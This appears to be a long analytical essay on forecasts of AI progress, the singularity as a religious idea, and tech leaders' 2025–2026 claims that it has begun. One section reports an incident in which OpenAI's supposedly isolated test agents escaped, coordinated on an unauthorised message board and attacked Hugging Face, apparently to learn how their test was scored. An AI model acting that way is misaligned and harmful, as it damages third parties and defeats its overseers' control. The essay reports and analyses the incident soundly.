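The broad economic figures still looked normal in May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discusses an essay in which the journalist Derek Thompson noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Companies were adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI in a little under five years. That would be quick for a general-purpose technology, though a firm can count as a user long before it reorganises its work.

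Revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). This growth is the best evidence against slow diffusion. It partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that adoption figures don't measure how heavily people use AI, because revenue rises when existing customers use it more. But $70 billion is only about 0.2% of annual American output, some of it comes from abroad, and spending on AI doesn't measure how much customers gain from it.

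Software development shows how gains from AI can shrink from one stage to the next. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This supports the normal technology view better than the Census figures do, because the bottlenecks appeared even among programmers, who are some of the keenest users of AI. Downloads may lag behind releases, but diffusion theory also predicts a long lag.

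Benchmark gains have been large, but they don't favour either side. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best verified score was about 0.5% in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard test conditions. Kapoor and colleagues had said that AI might master this test by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expected high scores to translate poorly into useful work, so high scores alone don't contradict their view.

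Two other expectations in the joint statement look less certain. Both camps thought AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, but they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude reportedly produced with a human partner would come close to contradicting this.

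### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said it had found on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

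One can read this incident as a failure of ordinary security. The agents' isolation failed, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended. Least privilege and monitoring are meant to prevent such failures, so the obvious remedy is to apply them properly. Engineers would draw similar lessons from an accident at a chemical plant, without concluding that chemistry is beyond human control.

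The other reading is that ordinary tools don't behave this way. A faulty security scanner might probe the wrong company's computers, but it would not set up a channel to other scanners and get hundreds of them to join in. The agents also escaped from OpenAI, which has exceptional expertise, during a hacking test, when staff had good reason to expect trouble. A hospital or a small business would probably be worse at containing them.

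The two readings are compatible, since the first explains how the agents got out and the second concerns what they did. The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in the 2025 guide that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard", though it doesn't show that people can't control AI. It has little bearing on their economic argument, because agents that cause harm on their own don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about people who misuse AI.

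### What would prove either side wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade of the joint statement. They also say that if recursive self-improvement happens, they are more likely to be wrong, and likely to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Slow progress to strong AGI would not refute their view. Most individual surprises would not refute it either, because they regard their account of how technology affects society as its core, and they admit that this account seems almost tautological to people who share it. Their narrower predictions about forecasting, persuasion and jobs are easier to test.

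The joint statement sets no matching condition for the *AI 2027* group, but its members' forecasts imply one. In November 2025, three of them gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, so if it still hadn't arrived in the late 2030s, that would be strong evidence against their view. Full automation of AI research at a company would be an earlier and more informative test. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate dramatically at that point. If it did not, because the systems still lacked real-world data, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better explanation.

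Both camps said they were working together on measurements that could show in advance which of the two futures is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think agents must reach that threshold to have a large effect on a field, but that reaching it is not always enough. Their view would therefore begin to be tested in a field once agents crossed its threshold.

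## The singularity as religion and apocalypse

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while other critics compare belief in the singularity to belief in the Last Judgement. Those who make the religious comparison often treat three claims as one: that the belief resembles apocalyptic religion, that people hold it for religious reasons, and that it is therefore false. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a belief can resemble a religious one without coming from religion, and one that does come from religion can still be true.

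### How close the resemblance is

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, and present them with the authority of science: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who popularised Moravec's work.

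| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil powers rule the present age | Minds learn slowly, and what they know dies with the body | Bodies are frail, and death is a tragedy |
| New world | God creates a new heaven and a new earth | Machine minds spread through the universe in a "Mind Fire" | Intelligence fills the universe until it "wakes up" |
| Purified bodies | The dead rise in bodies that do not decay | People move their minds into machines | People merge with their machines and need not die |

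The religious idea of an apocalypse that brings a new world and new bodies fits well with writing about the singularity. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon copying a conscious patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer. The old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one made in the style and material of his choice. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that a universe filled with intelligence would be about as close to God as he could imagine.

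Alienation fits Kurzweil less well. The Jewish books 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which Geraci uses, were written in the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem and describe a world so corrupt that only God can put it right. Kurzweil is unhappy with the human body but not with the age he lives in, which he thinks is improving along a smooth curve. In his account, engineers bring about the new world and nobody judges the wicked.

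Geraci later added dualism, a division of the world into two opposed sides, to the definition. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain that in AI the opposed sides are mind and body, or machine and biology, whereas ancient writers opposed good and evil. This makes the definition fit Kurzweil better but also looser, because someone who merely hopes that medicine will cure ageing meets part of it. Geraci and Robinson see a closer parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the world. Moravec similarly expected people to enjoy a comfortable retirement, paid for by automated companies, before machines left biological life behind.

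The theologian Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil with modern American preachers instead of ancient texts. In 1970 Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson published a detailed account of the end times. Jesus said that "this generation" would not pass away before the end came. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, so he thought the end could come within about 40 years of that date. In their account, Christ would suddenly take all believers up into the air in the rapture and give them bodies that don't age or feel pain. After seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of peace, he would loosen the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil also puts the great change within a generation, promises an end to ageing, and expects people eventually to rearrange much of the matter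 in the universe into computers.

Both men also appeal to a track record. Lindsey argued that the Hebrew scriptures had correctly predicted the life of Jesus and so should be trusted about the future, while Kurzweil extends measured trends in computing. Kurzweil's track record differs in an important way, because anyone can check next year whether computing power has stayed on his curve. Christians disagree about dates as much as singularity writers do. Rick Warren, another best-selling pastor, called it futile to speculate about exactly when Christ will return.

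Lindsey's rapture is the source of a well-known joke about the singularity. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. All three science-fiction writers knew the idea well and used it in their own work. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow admitted that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system.

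Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Ruby Thelot describes six stages that most millenarian stories share:

1. The present world is soiled or broken.
2. A prophet warns of what is coming.
3. A period of suffering follows.
4. Humanity's survival is at stake.
5. A god, or in secular versions a breakthrough, saves it.
6. A perfect world begins.

In the AI version, human bodies and minds are flawed, and superintelligence is on its way. People lose their jobs and a misaligned machine threatens everyone, but researchers solve alignment just in time and an age of abundance follows.

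This template fits too many things to be much use as a test. Thelot's secular example is a group of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If an asteroid really were heading for Earth, an accurate report would go through most of the same stages. The template also fits the most pessimistic writers badly, because they expect neither rescue nor paradise. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* similarly distinguishes millenarian movements, which expected Christ to create a permanent utopia, from modern fears that technology will simply destroy civilisation.

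### Borrowed from Christianity, or from a common wish

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that medieval monks came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. In his account, the builders of spacecraft and thinking machines, including many who weren't religious, inherited this hope. Geraci agrees in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity* that the salvation promised by science and technology comes from Christian theology.

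The sociologist James Hughes has a different explanation. Hughes is a transhumanist, meaning that he favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. In a 2012 essay on the "techno-millennial imagination", he described the wish to transform human life as ancient and common to many cultures. Before the Enlightenment, people could express it only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practice, and afterwards some of them turned to science. On this view, religious and technological hopes resemble each other because both express the same wish, which people can have without knowing Christian scripture. Hughes and Noble could both be partly right, since people may share a wish but express it through the images of their own culture. But if the Christian inheritance Noble describes were the main cause, hopes and fears about superhuman AI should be weaker in countries that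 Christianity did little to shape.

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Hughes warned that millennial thinking distorts judgement. People who expect paradise may overlook dangers on the way, and people who expect doom or a saviour may stop trying to affect the outcome. But he also thought such hopes can move people to do useful work, so he wanted them to keep the hope and watch for the bias.

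### Why people believe it

One simple explanation for the singularity's appeal is that it comforts people who are afraid to die. The writer Piero Scaruffi argues in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that traditional religions offered God's mercy as the only remedy for death, while the new technological religion offers longer life on Earth. He thinks it may become the religion of a largely atheistic industry.

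The evidence that fear of death drives singularity forecasts is weak. If it did, one might expect people to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them, but Armstrong and Sotala found little sign of that. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that his expectations look like religious ones, but denied that he had been searching for a substitute faith. He said he had started studying technology trends to time his own inventions. People don't always report their own motives reliably, so his denial is weak evidence. The theory is harder to apply to people like Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, because that belief offers no comfort about death.

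Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the despairing visions of AI, according to Geraci and Robinson. In other work, she points out that members of online communities that aim to perfect human rationality openly mock religion but return to religious tropes and stories. This is good evidence of how they talk but weaker evidence of why they believe what they do, since people often use religious language for anything very large, as physicists did when they named the "God particle".

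### The charge of fideism

A different criticism is that believers have no proper evidence, whatever their motives. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) recognise three possible bases for believing in something momentous and so far unseen. A rationalist requires a proof or a deductive argument, an empiricist requires direct perception, and a fideist believes without evidence, or even against it.

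Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord consider belief in a singularity within a century or so to be fideism, or belief based on faith rather than reason. They think the abstract arguments for it fail and that observation counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that attempts conversation. They see no place for fideism in science and engineering, though some philosophers respect it in religion.

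They expanded the argument in 2012 with Paul Bello, and part of it challenged Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually exist. They pointed out that this premise isn't certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, in which case computers would never catch up. Michael Anissimov, a singularity advocate, replied that they had given no reason to think human minds work like that, and that cognitive science mostly treats thinking as something a computer could in principle do.

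Vinge replied more generally that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that forecasts of technology can rarely be tested by a decisive experiment. He thought planners should instead prepare for several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He was also relaxed about the accusation of faith, because he thought entrepreneurs without some faith would fail less often but would also delay or lose many good inventions.

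Vinge identified the main weakness of the charge that belief in the singularity is religious. Governments use partial evidence to prepare for pandemics that nobody has seen or can prove will come. If "faith" is defined broadly enough to include all such planning, calling something faith is no longer a criticism. The charge does apply to people who are certain of the singularity or of its date. A reader of the 2011 version suggested a similar distinction between the many who preach the singularity and the few who try to understand it as a possible event.

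The toddler comparison has also become a problem for the argument, because chatbots now converse fluently. By the Bringsjords' own empiricist standard, machines' conversational ability counted against the singularity in 2011 and now counts slightly in its favour, though it is far from enough to establish that one will happen. The 2012 version claimed only that people who believe in the singularity lack good grounds, not that it won't happen.

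### The TESCREAL genealogy

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the hope for AGI to 20th-century eugenics rather than to Christianity. Their 2024 paper groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' members range from people who want to redesign the human body to people who want charities to use better evidence. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements have overlapping members and funders, share a vision of a technological utopia, and descend from eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also wrote *Religion Without Revelation* and later led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop pursuing AGI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks,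 which engineers can test properly.

In 2023, when the acronym was new, Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored left-wing supporters of the same technologies. The grouping also hides large disagreements among its supposed members. Some want to build AGI as quickly as possible, others want governments to ban it, and many effective altruists have given most of their money to causes such as malaria prevention.

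Showing that two movements share a goal is much harder than showing that they share members. Lawfare's review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker makes a more modest claim, that Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil created a "loosely shared vision" long before ChatGPT. That is easier to defend, given how much the three disagreed about curves and predictability.

The history still matters to the political question of whose idea of a better human the technology would serve. Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for leaving race and colonialism out of his account of Apocalyptic AI. Thelot asks who would get into the new paradise, given that facial recognition already misidentifies Black and brown faces and hiring software excludes disabled applicants. These concerns would be just as serious if the singularity were certain to happen, so they are not arguments that it won't.

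### Whether any of this makes the belief false

Belief in the singularity could be correct even if every believer had come to it through fear of death or a childhood full of sermons. Concluding that it is false for that reason would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are poor evidence about chemistry, but later experiments confirmed the ring.

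The origin of a belief matters when someone's conviction is the only evidence for it. If a person would believe in the singularity whether or not it was coming, his belief is not evidence that it is, and others should look at his arguments instead of his confidence. The same applies to sceptics. Anissimov suspected that doubts about machine intelligence often come from an old intuition that humans have something special that no machine could copy, much as people once explained behaviour by an immaterial soul. If a religious origin were enough to refute a belief, it would refute these doubts too.

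Thelot argues that because AI warnings resemble old prophecies, they matter less for policymaking than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That conclusion doesn't follow from the resemblance. But Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, which supports a better argument, that a long record of failure is a good reason to doubt the next prediction of the same kind.

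Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating a chance from past results, gives a rough idea of how much doubt is warranted. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) probability of success, which is about 0.5% after 200 failures. Raising that to 10%, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster in the latest AI Impacts survey, would take evidence about 22 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. A general feeling of dread is much weaker evidence than that, but good measurements could be strong enough.

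The calculation also assumes that AI warnings belong on the list as its 201st item, although most of the others came from scripture. The record of extinction predictions is biased, because survivors would see a long run of failures whether or not the danger had been real. The record of promised paradises doesn't have this bias, because people could have observed one if it had arrived. The argument from failed prophecy is therefore stronger against Kurzweil's hopes than against Yudkowsky's fears.

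Earlier fears about technology are a better comparison than scripture. Palladium lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that people expected to end civilisation but so far have not. It finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. Fear that civilisation would end spread only after the First World War, when writers across the West began to warn that ever deadlier weapons would destroy it.

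Those writers were partly right. Weapons did become far more destructive, and some foresaw the bombing of cities, though they greatly overestimated what it would achieve. Their warnings also led people to act. Supporters of disarmament helped bring about the League of Nations and a treaty limiting the major powers' warships. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks afterwards like a failed prophecy, so simply counting failures makes the people who gave warnings seem worse at forecasting than they were. But it would be just as wrong to assume that somebody prevented every disaster that didn't happen.

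Nuclear war and climate change are also the usual reply to the argument from form. Stories about both have prophets, a time of suffering and a threat to humanity, and both dangers are real. Climate scientists' projections of warming have been roughly right, even though the planet has not become too hot to live on. These examples are a good reply to anyone who dismisses AI warnings because of how they sound. But they don't support the warnings themselves, because governments have exploded nuclear weapons and thermometers record the warming, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Palladium itself says that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction of doom separately from the general pattern.

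How believers respond as time passes without the predicted event is more informative than their imagery. Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, on land that had belonged to the Panacea Society, a religious group founded in 1919. Its members believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden and spent decades asking the bishops of England to open a sealed box of prophecies. The last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return. By contrast, the AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts and revised its dates. Repeatedly moving a date can protect a belief, as it has for some religious groups, but a group that wanted only to do that would have little reason to publish the grades.

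### Believers who reject the comparison

Some people who expect AI to transform the world share critics' dislike of religious talk about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms, and he criticized AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He also predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. But he rejected the idea of a singularity that changes the world within seconds or days, because experiments take time and both institutions and physical laws limit the pace of change.

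In January 2026, Amodei told readers in *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. His own forecast was still dramatic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, quotes his warning that AI is about to "test who we are as a species". Amodei also called the coming period a rite of passage, a term from the study of religion and ritual.

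Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle by attacking anyone who spoke too plainly or sounded too weird. He has a point, because Amodei's phrase covers both using off-putting language and making demands that the evidence doesn't support. A person can do either without the other, and only the second is a reason to think a warning is wrong. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is also suspicious of calm prophets, because they present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe.

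Religious believers have less reason to be embarrassed by the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011) agrees that the singularity is not a religion but considers it compatible with religious views.

### Preachers, a pope and the Antichrist

Others discuss AI in openly religious terms. In autumn 2025, the technology investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, he argued that the Antichrist would win power by frightening people with talk of catastrophe, including AI disasters, then offering peace and safety under a world government. He said that in this century the Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

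Thelot's essay reads the pessimists' story as one in which the superintelligence is the Antichrist, deceiving people by pretending to be kind. Thiel instead gives that role to the people who want to stop it. Apocalyptic imagery can therefore be used to argue for racing ahead or for halting development, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

American preachers have long looked for new technology in biblical prophecy. Hal Lindsey took the Bible's "fire and brimstone" to mean nuclear weapons. Some preachers now connect AI to prophecy, for example to the passage in Revelation in which an image of the beast begins to speak.

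Pope Leo XIV compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. This is less apocalyptic than a Silicon Valley investor's comparison of AI's critics to the Antichrist. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers in the industrial age. He had already said that he took his name partly because of that letter. His message was still strong, as the title of USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) shows. The article, from the American bishops' conference, adds that church leaders have been meeting executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade.

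Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. The Associated Press's *To Make AI Morally Good, Tech Companies Are Turning to Religion* (2026) quotes him as saying of the moral questions AI raises, "These are not questions a lab can answer." Companies that consult religious traditions in this way want help teaching a chatbot right from wrong, and they could want it whether or not they expected a singularity.

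### American and Chinese imagery

The science-fiction writer Annalee Newitz argues that religion shapes how countries imagine AI. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which summarised Newitz's column in *New Scientist*, the American idea of superintelligence repeats a Christian picture of an all-powerful God ruling through a class of priests. Newitz compares AI pessimists and those who want to speed up AI development to sects arguing about God's intentions, and thinks such images pass from fiction into politics and regulation.

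The Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single almighty god. He said its gods are more like powerful neighbours with jobs to do, so people imagine AI as a tool, an official, an assistant or a member of the family. In his view, Americans ask who will save or condemn them, while people in China most fear being late to another industrial revolution.

Some official statements fit this contrast. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* describes an essay that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published on 13 September 2026, after a week of alarm in Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity. Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks that collect personal information. He did not mention human extinction. Religion is only one possible explanation for the difference,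 since a security minister in a one-party state has obvious reasons to worry about stability first.

Two months later the contrast looked weaker. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article in November warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slower development.

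The *Qiushi* article is evidence against the view that the fear of superintelligence depends on a Christian upbringing. The journal belongs to an officially atheist party in a country where, by Chen Qiufan's account, people imagine gods quite differently. The article shows that people can find the argument about goals persuasive without sharing the religious tradition that critics say produced it. But its writers may have taken the idea from Western authors, so it doesn't show that the fear would have arisen independently in China.

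## Claims that the singularity has begun, and their effect on opinion

Vinge, Good and Kurzweil all placed the singularity in the future. In 2025 and 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, xAI founder Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly that it had begun or was close.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | An essay on his blog |
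| January 2026 | Musk | "We have entered the Singularity" | A public statement |
| 31 January 2026 | Musk | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | A post about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |
| 19 May 2026 | Hassabis | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | The end of Google's I/O conference |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | A reply to a post about recent AI advances |
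| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The *Relentless* podcast |

The statements sound alike but rely on different ideas of the singularity, and some would be much easier to prove wrong than others.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argued that the transition would feel manageable to the people living through it because each new wonder soon becomes routine. He pointed out that AI tools already help researchers build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He accepted that this isn't the same as a system updating its own code without help.

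Altman's idea of the singularity belongs to the school of accelerating change. He wrote that progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back. Such a curve looks this way from every point on it. A quantity that doubles every year will always be about a thousand times larger in ten years, and was always about a thousand times smaller ten years before, so people in 1990 would have had the same view as people in 2026. A smooth exponential has no horizon to cross, so Altman's description of progress undermines his claim that the world has crossed one.

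Altman's remarks in the podcast interview are similarly hard to reconcile. He called the present "the moment" that he and his colleagues used to discuss, not very seriously, over lunch. But The Indian Express reports that he also described AI as advancing exponentially, with no single tipping point.

Hardly any observation could refute Altman's gentle version of the singularity. He expects the 2030s to be much like the present in the most important ways and wildly different in other very important ways, so he could claim to be right either way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. An uneventful year wouldn't count against Altman's view either, since the singularity is supposed to feel uneventful.

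Some of the essay's smaller predictions are testable. Altman thought that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights, and the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fulfill that prediction if the proof is correct. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, which The Indian Express overstated as a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by then.

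ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) similarly explained Altman's July remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself and has set off rapid progress. If this claim means that AI progress now sustains its own acceleration, the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is evidence against it.

Altman's essay also drew criticism from people who take the singularity seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the essay was meant to convince readers that everything will be fine. He thinks that by default it will not be.

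### Musk's posts and Hassabis's foothills

Musk did not define the singularity in any of these statements. Electrek (2026) reports that he also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity". That claim has a date, but nobody can check it without a definition. He made a related prediction in 2024, that AGI would arrive by 2025, and when that failed he moved the date to 2026.

Musk's January post about Moltbook suggests what he meant by the "very early stages". According to Fortune (2026), he added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. This is correct, since people use about 20 trillion watts, or roughly one part in 19 trillion of what the Sun emits. If energy use measures progress toward the singularity, the early stages could last a long time. At 2.5% growth a year, humanity would need more than 1,200 years to use as much power as the Sun produces.

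Musk has made a clearer forecast elsewhere. According to *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), he told the World Economic Forum early in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively within five years. The AI he describes resembles Good's ultraintelligent machine, and the forecast has a date, but there is no agreed way to measure humanity's collective intelligence.

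Hassabis told the journalist Reed Albergotti that he and others had debated the line "back and forth" before he used it to close more than two hours of product announcements. He describes the singularity as an era in Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*. At Stanford that week, in an interview introduced by McDowell (2026), he said he meant the period around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in 2030, give or take a year. He thinks its effect will be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times faster.

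Hassabis's position is the easiest of the three to test, because his date will be wrong if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031. He also said that people would look back in ten years and realise that they had been standing in the foothills, which will make little sense if there is still no AGI in 2036. The foothills metaphor makes a forecast sound like an observation. Hassabis based the forecast on the fact that AI agents had started to work and that coding and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

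His definition also requires only human-level AI with very large effects on society, so he could be right about the coming decade even if neither Vinge's singularity nor Good's intelligence explosion ever happens.

### The critics' replies

The AI critic Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the company leaders had defined the term. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tried several definitions himself and found that the world met none of them:

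- Technology that grows beyond human control: people can still switch AI systems off, and he thinks that greed is the main reason they don't.
- Kurzweil's merging of humans with machines: brain-computer interfaces are nowhere near that.
- The loss of foresight: he doesn't think people have reached the point where they can no longer see ahead.
- Good's ultraintelligent machine: by Marcus's count, current AI can do at most two of ten difficult tasks that he listed for a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage.

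The last reply is the most convincing. Good's machine has to far surpass people at every intellectual activity, so one clear failure shows that it doesn't exist yet. The same list is less useful as a test of AGI. Roytburg (2026) writes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the list is meant to make the abilities of a well-educated adult concrete, but one of the tasks is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few such adults could do.

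Marcus also points to companies that boasted that AI had let them cut staff and then quietly rehired people, which he calls the Klarna effect. This is evidence against claims that AI has replaced workers, but none of the four definitions mentions jobs. An intelligence explosion could start in a few laboratories while employers elsewhere were still hiring. Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer claim, and he doubts that any single moment will ever count as the singularity.

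Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, make a more technical argument in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They say a singularity requires both a system that repeatedly improves itself and machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, and they argue that current AI meets neither condition. A language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed after training, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack.

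The point about fixed parameters is correct, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine designs a better machine and need not change itself. An AI company could run the same loop with models that stay fixed after release, if each did most of the research behind the next. Riemer and Peter accept that models help to write code and generate training data, but object that people still start each round. How much of the work people do and how long each round takes matter more.

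The Week reports that Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks that current AI lacks continual learning. He compares it to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. This could slow self-improvement, because an AI that forgets a failed experiment may repeat it.

Riemer and Peter's second argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that humans and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. But a machine that was better than humans at nearly every task would count as superhuman even without such a scale. Current AI is far from that, as Riemer and Peter point out, since it fails at some things any child can do.

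Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses talk of a singularity as "all made up", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic 'complete nonsense'*. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he also urged officials not to let science fiction influence policy. His Axios interview appeared on 23 July, two days before Altman's podcast, so he was not responding to it.

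Six weeks later Huang announced that AGI had arrived, his third such declaration by Roytburg's count. He credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which he said OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not mention that test in September. His two positions are compatible, since AGI need not lead to a singularity. Both also suit a company that wants customers to be impressed by AI and governments to leave it alone.

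### Who gains from such claims

Critics often attribute talk of superintelligence to what the speakers gain from it. O'Sullivan argues that leaders who warn of catastrophe while building the technology cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. In his account, this role justifies huge investment, light regulation and leaving decisions to a few people. It also draws attention away from present problems, such as software that monitors warehouse workers.

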